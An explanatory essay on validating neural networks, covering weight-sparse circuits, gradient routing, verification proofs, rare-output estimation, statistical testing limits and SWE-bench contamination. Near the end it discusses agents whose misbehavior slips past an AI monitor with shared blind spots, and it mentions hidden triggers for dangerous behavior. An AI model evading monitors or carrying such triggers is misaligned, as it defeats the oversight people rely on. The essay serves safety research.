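Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, offers a simple explanation for some of the redundancy. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion weights on questions that require two steps. In one question about *The Lion King*, the model must identify Simba as the main character before it can reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer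 in 28 cases across the three models.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a detectable interaction. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so a subset could generally change the answer if its total effect was large enough. A decomposer can easily accept this kind of redundancy, because a list of the neurons and their approximate effects describes it. However, Yavuz selected these neurons for their effect on the answer, so the rest of the network may be less orderly.

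### Training with few connections

Developers could also train networks to have clearer parts, much as Newman wants modelers to write cleaner code. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

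The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar overall loss.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

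Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average shrinks as the text grows. Two open brackets among 10 words and symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02, which may be too weak to trigger the second closing bracket. When tested, the complete model did fail on long lists.

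Modular validation depends on this kind of success, in which researchers use what they know about the parts to predict how the whole model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. But they studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They considered the bracket circuit hard to trace without knowing the task in advance, because the 6 channels at its core have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

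Their tests also leave some doubt about whether the circuits are faithful. Deleting a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on the task, and keeping only those nodes preserved it. But the pruning program searches for any small set of nodes that performs well, and such a set could work differently on its own than inside the full model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and reported evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their average values is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

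Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

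| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore helps considerably, but about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule for when they matter. Even where a rule exists, it doesn't describe what the weight contributes.

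Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues reported the same limit in late 2026. GPT-3, an old model, has thousands of times as many weights.

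### Confining a skill to chosen weights

A less ambitious approach is to make only one skill separable from the rest of the network. Suppose a network computes y = x + r + f, with r and f starting at 0, and training on some unwanted behavior raises the output by 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises r and f to 0.5 each, so deleting f removes only half of what the network learned. If the training program blocks changes to r, then f rises to 1 and deleting it removes all of it.

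*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model has two sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector catches unintended behavior, the program blocks the update to the first set and doubles the update to the second, which keeps the total pressure to learn the same. The result depends on the detector. In the toy network, if the detector missed a fifth of the bad examples, r would rise to about 0.1 and that part of the behavior would survive the deletion.

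*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does something similar with hazardous knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. Hazardous texts change only the experts set aside for them and the routers, which choose between experts. General texts change only the other experts and the routers, and the program switches off the set-aside experts while the model processes these texts. Switching them off guards against entrenchment, because the rest of the model has to learn to work without the experts that developers may later remove. Blocking updates controls where new knowledge goes, but it does not move knowledge that the shared parts of the model already contain.

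Confining a skill to its own weights helps validation mainly by making the skill easy to remove, even if nobody understands how it works. Developers then have to test the whole model to check that the skill is gone and that the rest still works.

### From special networks to ordinary ones

Sparse transformers show that a network can learn from examples and still have parts that people can understand and use to predict its behavior. Holists therefore cannot argue that gradient descent always makes a network's parts inseparable. But a dense network may work differently, because its training lacks the pressure that keeps a sparse network's parts separate.

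Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share common circuits. They found that dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since models could fail on long inputs for several reasons. For a more direct test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, or "bridges", that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so it is still unknown whether bridges would work for a large commercial model.

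## Proofs and estimates built from knowledge of the parts

Gao and colleagues predicted from one circuit that their whole sparse model would fail on long lists. A guarantee would go further by proving from a network's weights that it behaves acceptably on every input in some range, or that it fails no more often than some stated rate. If knowledge of the parts could produce such guarantees for large networks, modular validation would work in its strongest form.

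### Bounding one layer at a time

Programs that verify neural networks try to prove that no input in a given range leads to an unacceptable output, much as formal methods do for ordinary code. A basic technique is to bound each layer in turn. The verifier starts with the range of the inputs and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take. It then uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and so on to the output. If the output range contains no unacceptable value, the network is safe on every input in the given range, including untested ones.

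These bounds are valid, but they can be very loose. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes y = x and z = −x, and its second layer adds them, so the output is always 0. A verifier that handles each layer separately tracks only the ranges of y and z, both −1 to 1, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 for the sum. A sum of 2 would require y and z both to be 1, which is impossible because z = −y. If each later layer added two copies of the previous result, the true output would still be 0, but the computed range would double each time, reaching −1,024 to 1,024 after the tenth addition.

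The verifier's results for both neurons were correct, but it lacked the relation between them, z = −y. Cancellation hid two faults in the toy climate model. Here it is harmless, and a method that treats the parts separately raises a false alarm.

One remedy is to keep track of such relations. Writing y and z as formulas in x shows that the sum is 0. But a ReLU neuron follows one formula when it is active and another when it is not, so 50 neurons that could each be active or inactive allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. The other remedy is to cut the input range into slices and compute bounds for each slice separately. With 100 slices of x, the bounds show that the sum lies within 0.02 of zero. With ten inputs instead of one, 100 slices of each would make 10²⁰ boxes to check.

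Verifiers therefore do best with small networks and narrow ranges of inputs. The widely used verifier alpha-beta-CROWN scales to image networks with millions of weights, according to its developers. GPT-3 has tens of thousands of times as many weights. Most of this work also proves only local robustness (for example, that no slight change to one particular photograph will change the network's answer), not how often the network is right.

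### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for a network over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starts, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention head and no blocks of ordinary neurons. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

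Each network has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This method requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use how the networks work. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to any number as to the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, about 77 percent of the attention goes to 50.

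Each of their 102 proof strategies combines a calculation on the weights with an argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst possible case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
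| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. To cover the input 10, 40, 7, 12, it checks simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 10, 40, 10, 12 and 7, 40, 7, 12. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. This takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input. The third proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst one in the group. The researchers could do this because they knew that the head gives such numbers little weight.

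The last two rows differ by a trick that handles cancellation between terms. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y is between 0 and 1 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimizing the two terms separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. But the second term depends mostly on y, and its average over z is −10y. Moving that average into the first term leaves 0 there and z in the second, so the bound becomes −0.1, which is exact. The researchers could use this trick only because they knew which terms varied together, and it doubled the accuracy they could guarantee.

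Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free parameters in an explanation that had to be filled in from observation, and found that proofs with fewer such parameters tended to be shorter. Among proofs of equal length, guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. They could not shorten the part of the proof about the copying step, where they did not know how the weights did the copying.

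This makes a proof a good test of an explanation, because a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any other method. The short proofs are disappointing as validation, though, because the third proof guarantees only that the network is right at least 70 percent of the time. Short proofs would be most valuable for networks with too many inputs to try, but those networks are also the hardest to explain completely.

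### Small errors that add up

No explanation accounts for every weight. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the attention circuit mostly measured the size of a number, and the component that did this was about 620 times as strong as the next. When the researchers replaced each matrix in the circuit with its simplest approximation, each replacement left a small error. They did not know how these errors combined, so the proof had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

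Follow-up work has made the explanations better and the proofs easier to produce, but has not removed this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a study of networks that learned group operations (a family of tasks that includes adding hours on a clock) obtained tighter guarantees from a more detailed explanation without lengthening the proof. But researchers still had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The 2026 paper shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. Its limit on the error at layer l has the form

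εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can amplify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error from describing the layer's computation with features. If K is 3 and t is 1 at every layer, the limit after ten layers is 29,524. Real errors might grow far less, but a proof cannot count on that.

Part of t comes from interactions between features. The proof treats each neuron as if one feature drove it, and counts the contributions of all the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of the total contribution to a neuron on average. When the researchers penalized the other contributions during training, that share rose to 60 percent, and the crosscoders reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The penalty changed the crosscoders' features but not the model, so some of the apparent interaction had come from the choice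 of features.

A stronger penalty increases the reconstruction error, which had risen by a quarter when the strongest feature supplied 92 percent. The researchers tried all this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful limits for single blocks of neurons, but none for the whole model.

### Estimating rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may do better to give up certainty and reason about typical errors instead of the worst ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has taken this approach. Its researchers try to estimate how often a network will behave in a given way, even when the behavior is too rare to show up in tests.

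Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often small language models would rank a particular word or word fragment first. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of a specified kind, such as fragments of Spanish or of Python code. The targets ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Wu and Hilton established the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion runs, then gave each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs. That many ordinary runs would miss a one-in-a-million event about 94 percent of the time.

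They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the target likely more often than they would normally occur, then gives them less weight to compensate. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as normal counts for a thousandth as much. The main alternative splits each activation just before the output into two uncorrelated pieces, then joins every first piece to every second piece, as though the two were independent. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

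Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. This is only modest support for using knowledge of the parts, because importance sampling uses the network's internals only to search for inputs that produce the target. But reasoning about structure can work when a search fails. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model scrambles its input with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. A well-hidden trigger for a model's dangerous behavior would be similarly hard to find by search.

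The weak point of the activation method is its assumption of independence, which can fail even when quantities are uncorrelated. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x² completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the assumption mainly leads to overestimates. Their method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those left pass each later one, then passing six thresholds has a probability of one in a million. This method avoids the independence assumption, but it depends on a fitted description of typical activations.

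When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the older one in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

### Why sampling is the method to beat

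Running a network on random inputs and averaging the results tests the whole system without any theory of the network, which makes it a fair standard for theories. Researchers can compare it with an estimate built from the parts, using the same network, question and amount of computing, and see which answer is closer. If the estimate built from the parts is reliably better, knowledge of the parts has added something that testing the whole with the same amount of computing does not provide. If it never is, a holist can fairly say that this knowledge contributes nothing to validating the network for that purpose. Holists and decomposers disagree most about whether knowing the parts improves predictions of the whole, and this comparison tests that numerically.

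The possible gain is enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true of a model's output. Suppose each is true for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

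Measuring this probability directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. But the estimate relies on the conditions being independent, and dependence between them is the most dangerous form of the interaction that worries holists. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

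ARC conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. An explanation could meet this standard trivially by stating the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network. It also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and the estimator has no structural reason for this, its estimate may count only those hundred, whereas sampling would extrapolate from them to the other inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it has definite opinions about which methods qualify.

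These explanations are not meant for people. ARC expects that one could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. A successful estimator would therefore make modular validation possible without helping anyone understand the parts. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the explanation, which ARC hopes to keep within the amount used to train the network.

### Networks with random weights

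ARC has outperformed sampling for one class of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out the corresponding description of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any input.

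For a single neuron this is a short calculation. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. For a whole layer, the method can also track how the activations vary together. With the same x, the neurons y = x and z = −x each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1, so

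variance of (y + z) = 1 + 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

The covariance accounts for the cancellation that the separate ranges missed. More accurate versions of the method also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time, which takes much more computation.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did especially well on rare events. One version used as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network to estimate probabilities of about one in 570,000, with a typical error under 30 percent. However, the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they do less arithmetic.

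Depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons in each, and K is the largest number of neurons whose relationships the method tracks together. With K = 3 and n fixed, going from four layers to 32 would raise this bound 512-fold. The version with K = 4 did worse than sampling at eight layers.

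ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then invited the public to find better methods for random networks 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a digest that a contestant compiled in August 2026 with help from a language model, found that layer-by-layer descriptions did worse than sampling. Errors in different layers partly canceled, so correcting the error in one layer could make the final estimate worse, much as repairing A did in the toy climate model.

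The best published entries used improved forms of sampling, but several teams used the network's structure to sample more efficiently. One team used a rough layer-by-layer description to identify the neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and spent its samples on the uncertain ones. Another used an estimate of activity in the sixth layer to correct its samples, which gave a 2.4-fold improvement. So knowledge of the parts can help a whole-system test even where it cannot replace one. The contestants with the best scores published nothing, and their methods may have been different.

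### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Random networks have no learned parts to understand, but every network begins training with random weights, so the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular relationships among many neurons important, and the current method would ignore them.

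The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for this step in very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate based on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
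| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None yet that matches sampling |

The smallest network only has to identify the smaller of two numbers. In effect, it multiplies each number by a constant and compares the results. Where the constants matter most, they differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. These mistakes make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all cases, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

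In the network with 432 weights, the researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. One of them holds the largest number seen before the latest one. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The hand-built network is also larger and more accurate than the trained one. It therefore shows one way to do the task, which may not be how the trained network does it.

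ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. Hilton (2026) still called the target "surprisingly difficult" in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to derive a language model's behavior from a complete account of its weights. These networks are a hard case in one respect, because they feed their activations back into themselves at each step, so most of their weights act repeatedly. Sampling also needs few runs to measure an overall accuracy of 95 percent. Knowledge of the structure has more to offer for rare failures, which take far more runs to measure by sampling, and it could be useful there even if it never beats sampling at estimating average accuracy.

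### Laws that need no list of parts

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, that describes networks mainly through aggregate quantities. Physicists can similarly predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any molecule. Their evidence that something similar is possible for networks includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing used to train it.

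Suppose that the part of a model's loss that training can remove falls by 10 percent each time developers double the computing. After ten doublings, about 35 percent of it remains (0.9¹⁰). Developers could predict this before training the model and without identifying any of its components. A holist could accept the prediction, since it concerns only the whole.

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous limits on the worst case, and they do not expect the theory to describe everything. Leaving out the worst case is a large omission for safety. If a model failed disastrously on one input in a million, and each failure added 10 to the loss on that input, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, so a law could predict the average very accurately and still miss the failures.

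They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expect each to support the other, not replace it. An aggregate law could help with the small errors that defeated the compact proofs. Researchers may never explain each error, but a well-tested law for how the errors usually combine would let an estimate account for how they cancel, as ARC's method already does in wide random networks. This estimate would not be a proof, and it would be only as reliable as the assumption that the leftover errors are unrelated.

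## How much tests of the whole system can establish

Where modularity has eroded, Lenhard falls back on testing the whole system, which means comparing the complete model's outputs with a standard without examining its internal workings. Statisticians can calculate how much assurance a given number of such tests provides.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

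(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million uses. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

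The 95 percent describes the test, not the model. A model with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. So if developers test 100 versions that each fail three times in 10,000 on average, about five will get through 10,000 tests without a failure by luck.

### Miles and flight hours

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, testers would need

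3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the best case. If a car's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80 percent chance of showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, if it really is, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The rate for human drivers also changes, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles as recently as 1994.

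Testing works much better for more common failures. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. So a test program can give good evidence about injuries while establishing almost nothing about deaths.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is right, but a fleet of that size would consist mostly of cars that customers already use, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to sell them. Waymo has accumulated its driverless miles largely while carrying passengers.

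Aviation sets a much harder target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test for such a target. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

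Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could take much less time. If a program receives one input a day in service but each input takes only a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait falls from a million years to about 16 months. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers cannot run it much faster than real time.

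Language models are easier to test at this scale, at least on short tasks. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, testers need to run 3 million prompts without a failure. At ten seconds per prompt, 1,000 copies of a model would finish in about eight hours. But if each test takes an agent a day, the same 1,000 copies would need about eight years. People or programs also have to judge the results. One person who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

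### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually fix the faults they find in testing, so the trend of improvement might be used to estimate the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. They extrapolated the trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

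Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress from testing slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the system for another long period without failures. The problem is more serious for neural networks, because fine-tuning a model to remove one bad behavior can change many others. Strictly speaking, the old test results then apply only to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

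### What else could justify confidence

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of future failures directly but requires a starting belief. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a program will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a one in a million chance of running another billion. Any greater confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test. For example, engineers who want even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially have to believe before they begin that the system will run that long. Littlewood and Strigini therefore reviewed the evidence that might justify such a belief.

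A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90 percent, which is far too low for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

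They also considered calculating the reliability of the whole from the reliability of its parts, which is a quantitative form of modular validation. Engineers do this successfully for parts that wear out. It works less well for design faults, because engineers usually base their account of how the parts interact on the design, which may itself be wrong.

The most ambitious version of this idea has several teams write the same program separately and lets the majority decide each output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about

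3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on one in 10,000.

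Testing can't justify the assumption of independence for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers who tested such a system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

The same problem arises when developers use one AI model to monitor another, a practice that *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as typical. If an agent misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one case in 100, multiplying the two rates suggests that one task in a million goes wrong unnoticed. But the monitor's developers measured its miss rate on examples of misbehavior they had collected or invented. If the agent's real misbehavior is harder to spot, perhaps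 because the two models have similar blind spots, the true figure could be close to one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no problem that qualified. Even such a proof would not rule out a mistake in the description it started from. Estimates made from a network's structure could also add evidence, but so far they have outperformed sampling only on random or very small networks.

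Combining several kinds of evidence helps, and Bayesian reasoning is a rigorous way to do it. But Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest, because a moderately good track record followed by a moderately long test still leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability shown and the reliability required. They concluded that engineers had no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Butler and Finelli saw two remaining options, accepting a lower target or giving up on measuring whether a system meets it, and found neither appealing.

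Engineers can also change the system so that weaker evidence is enough. *Design for Validation* recommends building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A later proposal by Littlewood and John Rushby, the subject of *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If the main system fails on one occasion in 1,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup has any fault, then the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most

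0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

This avoids the problem of hard inputs, because a backup with no faults never fails, however hard the input. An assessor still has to justify the 1 percent, and a backup that simple has to be able to prevent the failure. It could cut power to a machine that exceeds a set speed, but recognizing harmful advice in a conversation would need a more complex one.

### Tests that resemble real use

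The rule of three assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose 1 percent of a model's inputs in use are of some unusual kind, and the model fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest. Its failure rate in use is one in 1,000, but it will pass any number of tests that leave out the unusual kind.

Engineers can sometimes cover unusual conditions for a mechanical system by testing it at higher loads than it will ever meet. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, which typically fails from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from excessive load. They also knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

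Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. A model that fails on one prompt in a million may be safe enough for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. The failure rate on random prompts is a poor predictor of how long an attacker will take to find it.

One particularly well-documented way a test can differ from real use is that the model saw the test questions in training. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI helped create this version of SWE-bench in 2024 but announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would no longer report scores on it. The research group Epoch AI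 labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI found that all three models it checked, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model supplied details of both the fix and the description when given only a problem's identification number. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and OpenAI's model recalled it from the software's release notes.

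Suppose a model has seen a share s of the questions and answers all of those correctly, and it can solve a share q of the rest. Its score is

s + (1 − s)q.

A model that can solve 60 percent of new problems would score 80 percent if it had seen the answers to half of the test. Seeing answers also weakens the evidence from a run with no failures. If a model passes all 10,000 tests but had seen the answers to 9,000 of them, only the other 1,000 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

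### Tests that repeat one another

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce a large set by taking a few situations and varying the names and numbers. If 10,000 tests come from 100 situations, and a model passes either all or none of the versions of each situation, testers have only 100 independent results. Their bound is then 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. The correct bound usually lies between these figures, and testers can estimate it by checking how often versions of the same situation give different results.

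Failures can also be dependent after release. A thousand copies of one driving model share the same weights, so a new situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail on the same day, whereas a thousand human drivers who each make a rare mistake will make it at different times and places. The average failure rate can be the same in both cases, even though the simultaneous failures could do much more damage.

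### Judges that make mistakes

A whole-system test compares outputs with a standard, and the standard can be wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because an earlier model did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some hidden tests required the code to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features the description did not ask for.

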